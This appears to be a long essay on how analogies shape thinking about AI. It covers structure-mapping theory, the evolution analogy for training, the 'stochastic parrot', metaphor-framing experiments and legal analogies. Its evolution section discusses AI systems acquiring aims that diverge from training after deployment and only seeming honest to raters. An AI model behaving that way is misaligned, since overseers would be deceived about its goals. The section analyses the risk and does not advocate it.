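People who hear that an atom is like the solar system don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow. Gentner (1983) proposed in *Structure-Mapping* that this is because people drop the attributes of single objects, such as the sun's colour, and keep the relations between objects, such as the fact that the planets revolve around the sun. For the same reason, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

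People don't keep every relation either. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the second relation carries over to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a connected system of relations:

force = G × (sun's mass) × (planet's mass) / distance²

Gravity acts on both the sun and the planet, but the planet is lighter and accelerates more, so it circles the sun rather than the reverse. Temperature is not part of this system of relations. An atom has a similar system, with electrical attraction in place of gravity. Gentner called the preference for connected relations systematicity.

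But people often don't choose their analogies this way. A later overview, *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), describes an experiment in which people argued a case by analogy after seeing a film that offered a parallel, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film when it resembled the case on the surface, but only 30% did when the surface resemblance was low. A chatbot that calls itself "I" and makes polite conversation resembles a person on the surface, so a person is probably the first comparison that comes to mind, whether or not it is the most informative.

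A well-matched system of relations can also mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Antarctica matches today's Mars, which is also frozen, more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life harder, so the comparison gives a better reason to expect life on ancient Mars, despite the worse match.

### Bartha's test

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a two-step test for analogies. The first step is to state how the shared features are connected with the conclusion in the source. The second is to check that the target has no known difference that would break this connection; other differences don't matter.

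The encyclopedia applies the test to a mathematical guess. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so the guess is that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area.

For a rectangle with sides a and b, fixing the perimeter fixes a + b, and the area is ab. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. With a perimeter of 20, for example, a 5 × 5 square has an area of 25 and a 6 × 4 rectangle has an area of 24. That is the connection in the source. For a box with sides a, b and c, fixing the surface area fixes ab + bc + ca, and these three numbers also have a useful product:

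ab × bc × ca = (abc)²

The right-hand side is the volume squared. The rule about products also holds for three numbers, so the volume is largest when all three are equal, which makes the box a cube. None of the differences between rectangles and boxes invalidates this argument.

Suppose the bank makes its new clerks take an exam, and clerks who pass rarely mislead customers. The assistant gets top marks, so a manager concludes that it will rarely mislead customers either. The exam works for clerks because nobody can memorise every possible question, so those who pass have probably understood the bank's products. But the assistant may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in its training text. Its marks are therefore not good evidence that it understands the products, and the manager needs to test it on new questions.

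Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises the same problem in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). Tests for people assume that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet. She reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on later ones.

Some philosophers doubt that any general test can work. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) discusses John Norton's view that each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject and that philosophers should stop searching for a universal scheme. In practice, Norton's and Bartha's views often lead to similar work, because Bartha's second step also requires finding out the facts about the target.

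### Training as evolution

One of the most disputed analogies in AI safety compares training an AI system to biological evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, uses it to argue that developers will struggle to give a system the goals they intend.

Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves, including copies in relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Selection produced people who enjoy sex and sweet food, and for most of human history, acting on those desires spread their genes. People still have these desires, but they now use contraception and eat ice cream, so acting on the desires no longer spreads their genes as it once did. Training similarly favours weights that score well. A network might therefore acquire aims that produce high scores during training but quite different results afterwards.

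People draw a second conclusion from the analogy, known as the sharp left turn. Human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards. An AI system's abilities might jump in the same way, and the training that had made it behave well might not carry over to its new abilities.

The main features sort as follows under Hesse's three headings:

| Heading | Evolution and humans | AI training |
|---|---|---|
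| Positive | Selection keeps genes that lead to more descendants | Training keeps changes to the weights that improve the score |
| Positive | People now live in conditions their ancestors never met | Users give AI systems tasks unlike those in training |
| Negative | Genes build a brain, which then learns for itself | Training adjusts the network directly |
| Negative | Most of what an animal learns dies with it | The network keeps what it learned in training |
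| Negative | Nobody supervised the process | Developers can choose the data, run tests and retrain |
| Neutral | People want things that used to lead to reproduction | Will a system want things that used to lead to high scores? |
| Neutral | People who understand genetic fitness still don't pursue it | Will a system that understands its developers' wishes act on them? |
| Neutral | Human abilities suddenly shot ahead | Will an AI system's abilities do the same? |

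The first conclusion depends on selection having acted on results. When sex reliably led to children, a desire for sex and a desire for descendants had much the same results, so selection did little to favour the second. This requires only a process that acts on results and two aims that lead to the same results while the process is running. Training can meet both conditions, as when a mouse might be following either the cheese or the lamp above it.

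### Pope's objections and the replies

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the leap in human abilities had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but that learning disappears when they die, and only their genes carry on. Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

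2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments

Evolution takes one step per generation. If people pass on through culture just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, the next generation receives more than 100,000 adjustments, so culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, and the results stay in the weights. They don't discard nearly all of the learning from billions of steps, so there is no comparable store of wasted learning for a system to unlock. Pope compares reasoning from evolution to worrying that your car will explode because another manufacturer, run by "insane space clowns", used landmines as hubcaps. He accepts that progress could still become very fast, for example if AI systems speed up AI research, but he thinks researchers should study that process directly.

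One reply is that Pope misdescribes evolution. Chimpanzees and some other animals also learn from their elders but have had no leap like ours, so culture alone may not explain the human leap, and changes in the brain could have mattered too. A second reply is that training has changed since 2023. Developers now have models work through long chains of reasoning and reward them for the final answer, so much of the work in each attempt is lost when the attempt ends, a little as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If Pope's explanation is right, we should watch for systems that pass on what they learn without changing their weights, for instance through saved notes. Despite these replies, the difference he found seriously weakens the argument for a sharp left turn.

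His case against the first conclusion is less convincing. He argues that each modern person learns from birth in the modern world, so she is a fresh training run on different data rather than an ancient person moved to a new environment. Her behaviour therefore doesn't show what a finished system does when conditions change. Defenders answer that selection shaped the genes, and that the genes did end up in new conditions. On either description, people ended up with desires that no longer produce the results they used to.

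Pope's longer essay, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, makes a stronger point. Evolution couldn't make ancient humans want genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas language models learn about human values from their training text.

Modern people do have the concept of fitness, and they still don't care much about it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that spread your genes as efficiently as possible. Few people would. Understanding a goal therefore isn't enough to make someone want it. But this doesn't fully answer Pope, because people learned about fitness long after evolution had shaped their desires, whereas language models learn the relevant concepts in pre-training, before developers shape the assistant's behaviour. That order probably makes it easier to train a system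 to be honest, but it doesn't guarantee success, because a system that is honest and one that only seems honest to its raters can receive the same scores.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* draws an optimistic conclusion from the same history. Humans have become enormously numerous, so the human brain is a great success by evolution's measure. The essay adds that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we should find traces of earlier ones that died out. The absence of such traces is weak evidence, since we would also find none if intelligence of this kind hardly ever evolves. The population figures are a fair point about results so far, but someone worried about AI wants to know what happens when an agent's aims differ from what it was trained for, as human aims do when people use contraception.

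### How much one example can support

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one character announces empirical evidence about AI and then brings up human evolution. The other had expected evidence about AI itself. Both have a point, because "plausible" has two senses. The encyclopedia distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion more probable from those that only show it is worth investigating. Human evolution refutes the claim that selecting for a result always produces a creature that wants that result, but a single counterexample doesn't show how often selection produces a creature that doesn't.

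Pope would go further and stop citing evolution as evidence about the pace of AI progress, since we understand the mechanism and it doesn't apply to AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would also rule out most arguments from past cases. The objection is fair when there are many cases, because a pattern across dozens of technologies could be informative even if nobody understood the cause, as Franklin's list was. But human evolution is a single case, and without the mechanism, little connects it with AI.

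The analogy is therefore a good reason to run tests but a poor basis for confident forecasts. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in the argument, since critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but the claim in the book's title is so certain that it needs more support than an analogy with one example can give.

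### The stochastic parrot

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language from its training text "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that the selection of pieces is partly random.

Bender had set out the argument behind the phrase a year earlier with Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the two people. It can manage small talk, but when the other person faces a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because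 it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

Unlike most metaphors, this one came with testable predictions. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got useless replies. GPT-2 also couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no system trained only on text would solve such problems.

OpenAI published GPT-3 the same year. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that the largest version of GPT-3 got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 such problems, so the network probably had not memorised most of the answers. GPT-3 was also a base model, so it directly tests a prediction about systems trained only on text.

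Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that by 2026 AI systems had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing mathematical problems. These results are more impressive than GPT-3's subtraction but a less direct test, because developers now give such systems extensive training beyond text prediction. They still refute the claim that a chatbot can't do mathematics, if that is what someone means by "parrot".

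Barak's second argument compares two versions of GPT-3. Developers measure how well a network predicts text by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The version with 13 billion weights had a loss of 1.97, and the largest version, with 175 billion, had a loss of 1.73. These correspond to typical probabilities of 14% and 17.7%. Barak says the larger network was only a slightly better parrot, yet it scored 94.2% on subtraction, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one.

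This damages the metaphor less than it seems to, because a large change in a few places can barely move an average. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability of the right answer rises from 9.2% to 94.2%. The average loss then falls by ln(94.2/9.2)/1000, or about 0.002, which is 1% of the difference between the two networks. A defender could still call the larger network a much better parrot of arithmetic, but "parrot" would no longer imply that the system will fail at sums it hasn't seen.

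### What the parrot got right

The metaphor also suggests a good experiment, which is to change a familiar problem so that remembered text no longer fits. Mitchell describes one by researchers at Apple. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, and the size of the five kiwis is irrelevant. A solver that follows the usual pattern of such problems, in which every number matters, might subtract 5. All the models the team tested did substantially worse on problems with distractions like this.

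Gentner reports a similar result for analogies. GPT-3 had seemed to solve analogy puzzles well, but a 2024 study found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on puzzles that were not in their training data. Both experiments used older models, so the results may not apply to current ones, but they suggest that those models relied on familiar wording more than one would expect from their best scores.

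Bender and her colleagues also asked what is in the training text and whose views it overrepresents. If a system reproduces patterns from its training text, it will probably reproduce prejudices too, and collecting more text doesn't necessarily help if the same groups write most of it. These questions don't depend on whether the system understands anything. The bank's assistant could be excellent at arithmetic and still describe customers from a poor district as bad risks. Barak, who dislikes the metaphor, agrees that many of the paper's criticisms would stand without it. Researchers were already studying bias in language software before the phrase made the issue better known.

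The parrot analogy is more closely connected to misplaced trust. When people read fluent text, they assume that somebody meant it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that used simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. If a user typed "You hate me", the program swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase, producing "What makes you think I hate you?" The reply sounds attentive, but any understanding comes from the reader. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a parrot has a reason to check its fluent statements before acting on them.

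### Meaning and performance

Defenders of the metaphor can reply that it concerned meaning, so success at mathematics doesn't refute it. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them, and argue that a system trained only on words has no access to those intentions. On this view, even a perfect answer to the question about the bear would not show that the octopus understood the question.

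The defence is consistent, and Bender still holds a version of it. She argues that a language model only outputs likely next words, and that people who test it mistake the result for reasoning. She also objects to inferring a general ability from a benchmark when nobody has a theory of how the system beats chance. She says Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was trying to defuse the criticism when he tweeted in 2022 that he was a stochastic parrot, "and so r u".

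But Bender and Koller also made claims about performance. They used the octopus's failure to show what a lack of meaning would lead to, and gave GPT-2's failure at arithmetic as an example. If systems without meaning can pass these tests, defenders can keep the claim about meaning only by giving up the predictions that made it testable. By Lakatos's standard, this is a poor repair unless they offer new predictions. A user deciding whether to trust an assistant's calculation also learns little from being told that the assistant doesn't mean what it writes.

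Bartha's test helps explain how the phrase misled people. A real parrot's speech shows no understanding partly because the bird repeats set phrases whatever the question. A language model composes new answers that fit the question, so this reason doesn't apply to it. Bender and her colleagues never relied on this reason, since their argument was about words and intentions. But people who later picked up the phrase without the argument could reason only from the comparison with a parrot.

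### Whether such metaphors help

Mitchell (2024), in *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, begins with the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who compared talking to a chatbot with meeting a space alien. In a passage excerpted by RightsTech (2024), she says that the variety of metaphors shows how deeply researchers disagree about language models, and she quotes the view that metaphors are "all we have for the moment". Some metaphors are so familiar that people no longer notice them. According to the National Education Policy Center's *AI … Minding Our Language*, Mitchell includes "neural network", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" itself among the terms that compare AI to a mind.

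Barak is more suspicious of analogies. He regards modern AI as fundamentally new and distrusts articles that tell the public it is just like something else. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web and asked what use a blurred copy is to people who still have the original. Barak answers that ChatGPT already had 100 million users, who evidently found it useful. He calls the shoggoth a perfect metaphor because nobody knows what a shoggoth is, so everyone can agree with it.

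Even so, Barak uses metaphors in his own teaching and research. He recommends narrower claims, such as "this aspect of AI is like X". In Hesse's terms, this means stating the positive analogy and leaving the rest open. The advice is sound and compatible with Mitchell's view. Even if people can't do without metaphors, they can write down what each one leads them to expect.

Barak thinks human learning is a better model than ordinary statistics for how networks learn. People learn best when easy lessons come before hard ones, so if the metaphor holds, networks should benefit greatly from the same order. Barak wrote in 2023 that he had yet to see a convincing demonstration that they do, and he kept the metaphor but stopped relying on it for that conclusion.

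## Experiments on metaphors and what people think about AI

Barak and Mitchell disagree about how much metaphors help people think about AI, but both assume that metaphors affect what people think. Psychologists can test this assumption by giving people texts that differ only in their metaphors. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people to imagine a real wild beast or a real virus loose in a city. Those who imagined a beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. If people apply the same reasoning to crime, calling crime a beast should make them favour police and prisons, and calling it a virus should make them favour social reform.

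In the first experiment, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking" in its neighbourhoods. The other half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise from 330 murders a year to over 500. The students then wrote what they thought Addison should do. Two people sorted the answers into enforcement and reform without knowing which version each student had read.

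The other four experiments varied where the metaphor appeared and what the readers had to do:

| What readers saw | What they did | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several beast or virus words | Proposed a solution | 74% | 56% |
| One word, in the first sentence | Proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
| The word in a separate synonym task, then a report without it | Proposed a solution | 64% | 65% |
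| One word, in the first sentence | Picked one of four topics to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One word, in the last sentence | Picked one of four topics to investigate | 31% | 36% |

The third experiment suggests that readers have to see the word "beast" applied to crime, not just see the word. The last suggests that the metaphor has to come early. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think that readers use it to interpret what follows, so they understand a phrase such as "defense systems have weakened" differently depending on whether the city is under attack by a beast or has an infection.

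They also asked readers which part of the report had influenced them most. Only 3% in the first experiment and 7% in the second pointed to the metaphor. Most chose the crime figures, which were the same in both versions.

Because the question was about influence, the answers don't show how many people noticed the metaphor. In later samples, about 65% of readers who saw the opening sentence with the word left blank could fill in that word or a close synonym. Readers who had forgotten the word were influenced about as much as those who remembered it. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the same researchers' 2013 follow-up, had also found an effect on people who couldn't remember the metaphor.

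### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original experiments had no version without a metaphor and no record of what people thought before they read the report. They added a version that called crime a "problem". They also made a plainer copy of each version, replacing "in good shape" with "secure", for example, in case the other figurative phrases were keeping the beast or virus in readers' minds. The three labels and two styles made six versions.

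Readers ranked five remedies: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, better education, more welfare and jobs, and neighbourhood watch programmes. Steen and colleagues counted patrols, prison and neighbourhood watch as enforcement, as the earlier work had. Each reader's score, from 0 to 2, was the number of enforcement measures among their top two choices.

The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants, who read about the real city of Almere. The second had 259 American participants and used Addison again. Participants in both ranked the remedies before and after reading. The third, with 252 Americans, dropped the ranking before reading in case it was affecting the one after. These three experiments were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one, so Steen and colleagues ran a fourth with 1,026 people.

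The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the experiments. In the largest, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The plainer wording made no difference either. Reading about crime at all did make a difference in the two experiments that measured it. It raised the average score from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever version people read.

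Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five remedies, neighbourhood watch, differently. In an earlier survey, they had asked people to rate each remedy from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), and neighbourhood watch had averaged 59. When they repeated the survey in 2014, it averaged 37, while the other four ratings had hardly changed. They therefore reclassified it as reform.

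They applied the new count to 876 people's first choices, combining part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. Their published figures allow a comparison of the two counts:

| Neighbourhood watch counts as | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 54% | 61% |
| Reform | 34.0% | 29.6% |

The effect changes direction depending on how a single remedy is classified. The new classification is reasonable, because it comes from ratings by people who did not take part in the experiments. But even with it, the evidence for an effect is weak, since chance alone would produce a gap of 4.4 points or more about one time in six. Thibodeau and Boroditsky do get a significant result from a statistical model in which the effect can differ between the sexes, but its estimates imply an effect on women and almost none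 on men, whereas in 2011 the metaphors had influenced both equally.

Their other new experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch. They gave 521 people a choice between street patrols and education, and 61.0% chose patrols after "beast", compared with 53.4% after "virus". Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not strong. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a significant result, but they tested whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor (54.4% did), not whether the two groups differed. If the effect is real, the metaphor changed the choice of about 8 people in 100, less than half the effect in 2011. The earlier paper also reported that the metaphors divided people more than party politics did, but in the new experiment Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart, compared with about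 8 points for the two metaphors.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also denied that "problem" is a neutral word. When people rated how serious each word made crime sound on a 100-point scale, they gave "problem" 58, "virus" 78 and "beast" 80. This is a fair objection to using "problem" as a baseline, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the two metaphors.

Together, the experiments most plausibly show that a one-word metaphor can slightly change which remedy people prefer, but that the effect is fragile. Steen and colleagues suggest that it may also depend on the subject, because most people already understand crime well enough to think about it without a metaphor. If so, metaphors might have more influence on opinions about AI, which is less familiar.

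### Human-like wording about AI

Many critics object to saying that an AI system "thinks" or "knows" something, which they think misleads readers about what the system can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes readers' opinions. They took published articles about large language models and about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as YouTube and Amazon. They edited each article into a human-like version and a plain one with the same content, which made four packets. A fifth packet contained unedited extracts from articles that argue AI is dangerous.

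| Packet | Readers | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 175 | Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" |
| Language models, plain | 162 | Nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | "smart engines" |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | "complex sets of algorithms" |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons" |

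Hou and colleagues recruited American readers online between January and May 2026 and randomly assigned them to packets. Each of the four edited packets was seven or eight pages long. The researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, which left 815 of the original 900 readers.

Everyone answered questions before and after reading, in five groups:

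- Responsibility: if a chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, how much is the fault of the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system itself?
- Control: will people still be able to turn off very advanced systems?
- Work: will AI match doctors and teachers within 10–20 years, would the reader prefer it to them, and will it replace experts and human contact?
- Safety testing: how far can tests prevent harm?
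- Overall effect: is AI good or bad for society?

For each of the 13 resulting measures, Hou and colleagues compared how much opinions changed after the human-like version and after the plain one.

An ordinary significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't tell the researchers whether there is no effect or whether they have too little data. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors:

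Bayes factor for no effect = (probability of the data if there is no effect) / (probability of the data if there is one)

A factor of 3 means that the data are three times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it does. Someone who first thought an effect was as likely as not should then be 75% confident that there is none. Researchers usually treat factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

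When the data for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. Hou and colleagues also had readers describe a conversation with a chatbot, to see whether human-like wording spreads from what people read to what they write. The combined data gave weak evidence that it doesn't.

The results were less clear for language models alone. Seven measures favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and the question about teachers gave weak evidence of an effect. The inconclusive measures included loss of control and the AI system's responsibility for harm, the opinions one would most expect to change when a text describes software as thinking and deciding. For recommendation systems, ten measures favoured no effect and three were inconclusive.

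### What the warnings changed

Hou and colleagues included the packet about danger to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind, and it did on two measures. Readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (a factor of about 37). These factors describe how strong the evidence for a change is, not how much opinions changed.

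The evidence favoured little or no change on three measures: the responsibility of users, the responsibility of developers, and the combined measure of whether AI will replace workers. The other eight measures, including loss of control, were inconclusive. Even after pages of explicit warnings, readers were not clearly more worried that people would lose control of AI, though with only 97 readers the study could have missed a modest effect.

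The evidence on warnings is also weaker in one respect than the evidence on wording. Hou and colleagues tested the packet by comparing readers' answers before and after they read it. The questions about safety testing were different the second time, and everyone got them in the same order, so the second set may have drawn more doubtful answers regardless of the packet. This can't explain a difference between the human-like and plain versions, because both groups answered the same questions. The result for AI's overall effect on society is more reliable, because it comes from a single question about the same thing before and after.

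Hou and colleagues caution that an effect could be too small to show up among 815 people and still matter when millions read about AI, or that it could build up over months of exposure. Their participants were English speakers in the United States recruited through a survey site, and people on such sites differ from the general population in age and education. The study also covers only two kinds of AI.

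It also tests a narrower idea than the crime experiments did. "Beast" and "virus" suggest different remedies for crime, but a reader could accept that a chatbot "thinks" and still have no idea whether to regulate it, teach it or leave it alone. Comparing "alien" with "tool" would be closer to the original experiments.

### The metaphors people already use

People also come up with their own metaphors. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked over 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". They surveyed about 1,000 in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of the answers into 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief.

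They then scored each answer for how human it made AI sound. To do this, they hid the word "AI" in the sentence and had a language model estimate which pronoun would fit:

score = ln(probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it")

Comparing AI to a teacher gets a human-likeness score above zero because "He is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "It is a teacher". Comparing it to a library should score below zero. Cheng and colleagues used a related method to measure how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the period, the average human-likeness score rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%.

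The same people answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they planned to use it. Together, the common metaphors and the three scores accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% in willingness to use AI. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, while those who called it a god or a brain trusted it more.

Cheng and colleagues didn't assign anyone a metaphor, so these results are correlations. An illustrator may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it, after a company trained it on her drawings without paying her. A third factor, such as a good experience with a chatbot at work, could also make someone both trust AI and describe it warmly.

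One of the study's findings suggests that other factors also affect trust in AI. Women were more likely than men to describe AI in human terms, and people who did so generally trusted AI more. Yet women tend to trust AI less than men do. Telling people to think of AI as a brain might therefore not affect their trust in it. To find out, researchers would have to assign metaphors to people at random.

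### Frames for voters and legislators

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment within a nationally representative survey, in which some people read text describing AI as social progress and others read text describing it as Pandora's box. Those who read about social progress were more supportive of AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text.

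This is evidence that a frame can change opinions about policy. It is weaker evidence about metaphors, because the two frames also make different claims. Calling AI a Pandora's box implies that it will do great and irreversible harm, and a reader might become less supportive because she believes that. The comparison also doesn't show whether one frame raised support, the other lowered it, or both.

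Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, tested frames on US state legislators. In late 2021, they and a non-partisan think tank sent about 7,300 legislators one of six emails each, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a comparison group got only basic facts about the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed economic competition or social and ethical effects.

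Stories increased engagement by 30% compared with the basic email, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the basic email, 13 in 100 would have responded to a story. Expert information worked about equally well, and legislators were as interested in ethics as in economics.

"Engagement" here means that someone clicked on a link, or registered for or attended an online seminar. The person who clicked may have been a member of the legislator's staff. The result shows that a story can get the attention of legislators or their staff, which could matter a great deal for an issue that competes with hundreds of others. Schiff and Schiff didn't measure whether the story changed which risks legislators worried about or how they voted.

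### A word, an analogy, an argument or a product

People who say that "metaphors shape how we think about AI" may have any of four different things in mind. Suppose the bank's directors are deciding how closely to supervise its assistant:

| What changes | Example at the bank | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A single word | A memo calls the assistant a "clerk" or a "parrot" | Small effects at most, and they don't appear reliably |
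| A developed analogy | The memo explains how the assistant is like a clerk and what follows from that | Almost no direct evidence |
| An argument about risk | The memo argues that wrong answers will cost customers money | The clearest effects, though only on some opinions |
| The design of the product | The assistant has a name and a face and says "I" | These experiments didn't test it |

The evidence therefore best supports the claim that arguments about risk change opinions. Replacing "thinks" with "processes" is unlikely to change readers' opinions much right away, although advocates may have other good reasons to prefer accurate words.

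The experiments provide much less evidence about analogies such as comparing AI training to evolution. In the first crime experiment, the metaphor ran through the whole report, but the gap was hardly bigger than with a single word (18 points instead of 17). Steen and colleagues also found no extra effect from additional figurative phrases, but those phrases fitted a beast and a virus equally well. Neither team gave readers a reason to think that crime resembles a beast. Yudkowsky does give reasons for comparing training to evolution, so his analogy is partly an argument and may persuade people for the same reasons as other arguments. A fair experiment would give one group the analogy and another group the same reasoning about training without mentioning evolution.

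Product design needs separate experiments because users deal with the product directly. A customer who chats every week with an assistant that has a name and apologises for its mistakes gets far more exposure than someone who reads eight pages once. Hou and colleagues note that critics of human-like products have generally not measured their effects on users. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that it mattered whether designers presented a conversational agent as human or non-human, so a company deciding whether to give its chatbot a face shouldn't take reassurance from the weak results for wording.

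Most of these studies also can't detect whether a metaphor is conceptually useful by bringing a new risk to mind, because their survey questions already mention the risks. A question about whether people will be able to turn off advanced AI makes every respondent consider that risk, including those who would never have thought of it themselves. The answers can still show a change in how worried people are.

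In the crime experiments, when readers had to think of a solution themselves, 71% of the "beast" group and 54% of the "virus" group chose enforcement. When readers picked a topic to investigate from a list of four, the figures fell to 40% and 22%. The task also differed, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop of about 30 points is much larger than the gap between the metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think that seeing the alternatives made people more interested in reform.

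The bank could run a better test on its own managers. It would give half of them a memo that calls the assistant a clerk and the other half a memo that calls it a parrot, then ask both groups to list everything that might go wrong. If the "parrot" group more often mentioned fluent answers that nobody had checked, the metaphor would have helped them find a risk. The bank could then show everyone a full checklist and ask again. If the difference disappeared, a checklist would be an easier and more reliable way to get the same benefit, at least for risks that somebody has already thought of.

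## How analogies have directed AI research, regulation and court cases

The bank can test the effect of the word "parrot" by giving it to only half of its managers, but nobody can rerun a court case with a different analogy. Anyone who claims that a comparison changed a law or a ruling therefore has to argue from the historical record. Documents often show which analogy a judge or an official used, but rarely whether the decision would have been different without it.

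### From invention to the courtroom

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including an alien, a slave, a black box and the new electricity, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He argues that analogies can have an effect at five stages in a technology's history.

Invention is the earliest stage at which analogies influence AI. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected its comparison of people with machines, and Soviet scientists came to see computers as aids to human thought rather than thinking machines. Research moved towards managing large, complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The United States government,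 by contrast, ran a $1 billion programme from 1983 to 1993 to build thinking machines.

Analogies can also affect who studies a technology. Maas reports an argument that comparing software code to legal text encouraged lawyers to study what code does to people as well as how programmers write it.

The next stage is setting the political agenda. Descriptions of the injuries caused by blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines strengthened the campaigns against them. The same approach has worked less well against autonomous weapons, even when campaigners call them "killer robots".

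Calling AI a product leads officials to product safety law when they start to design rules. That law may miss dangers that arise while a developer is still building a system, and it is poorly suited to addressing rights violations that don't resemble consumer harm.

Judges often have to fit a new technology into an existing legal category. In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if judges treat the chatbot like a search engine, but may be liable for its false statements if they decide it creates content of its own.

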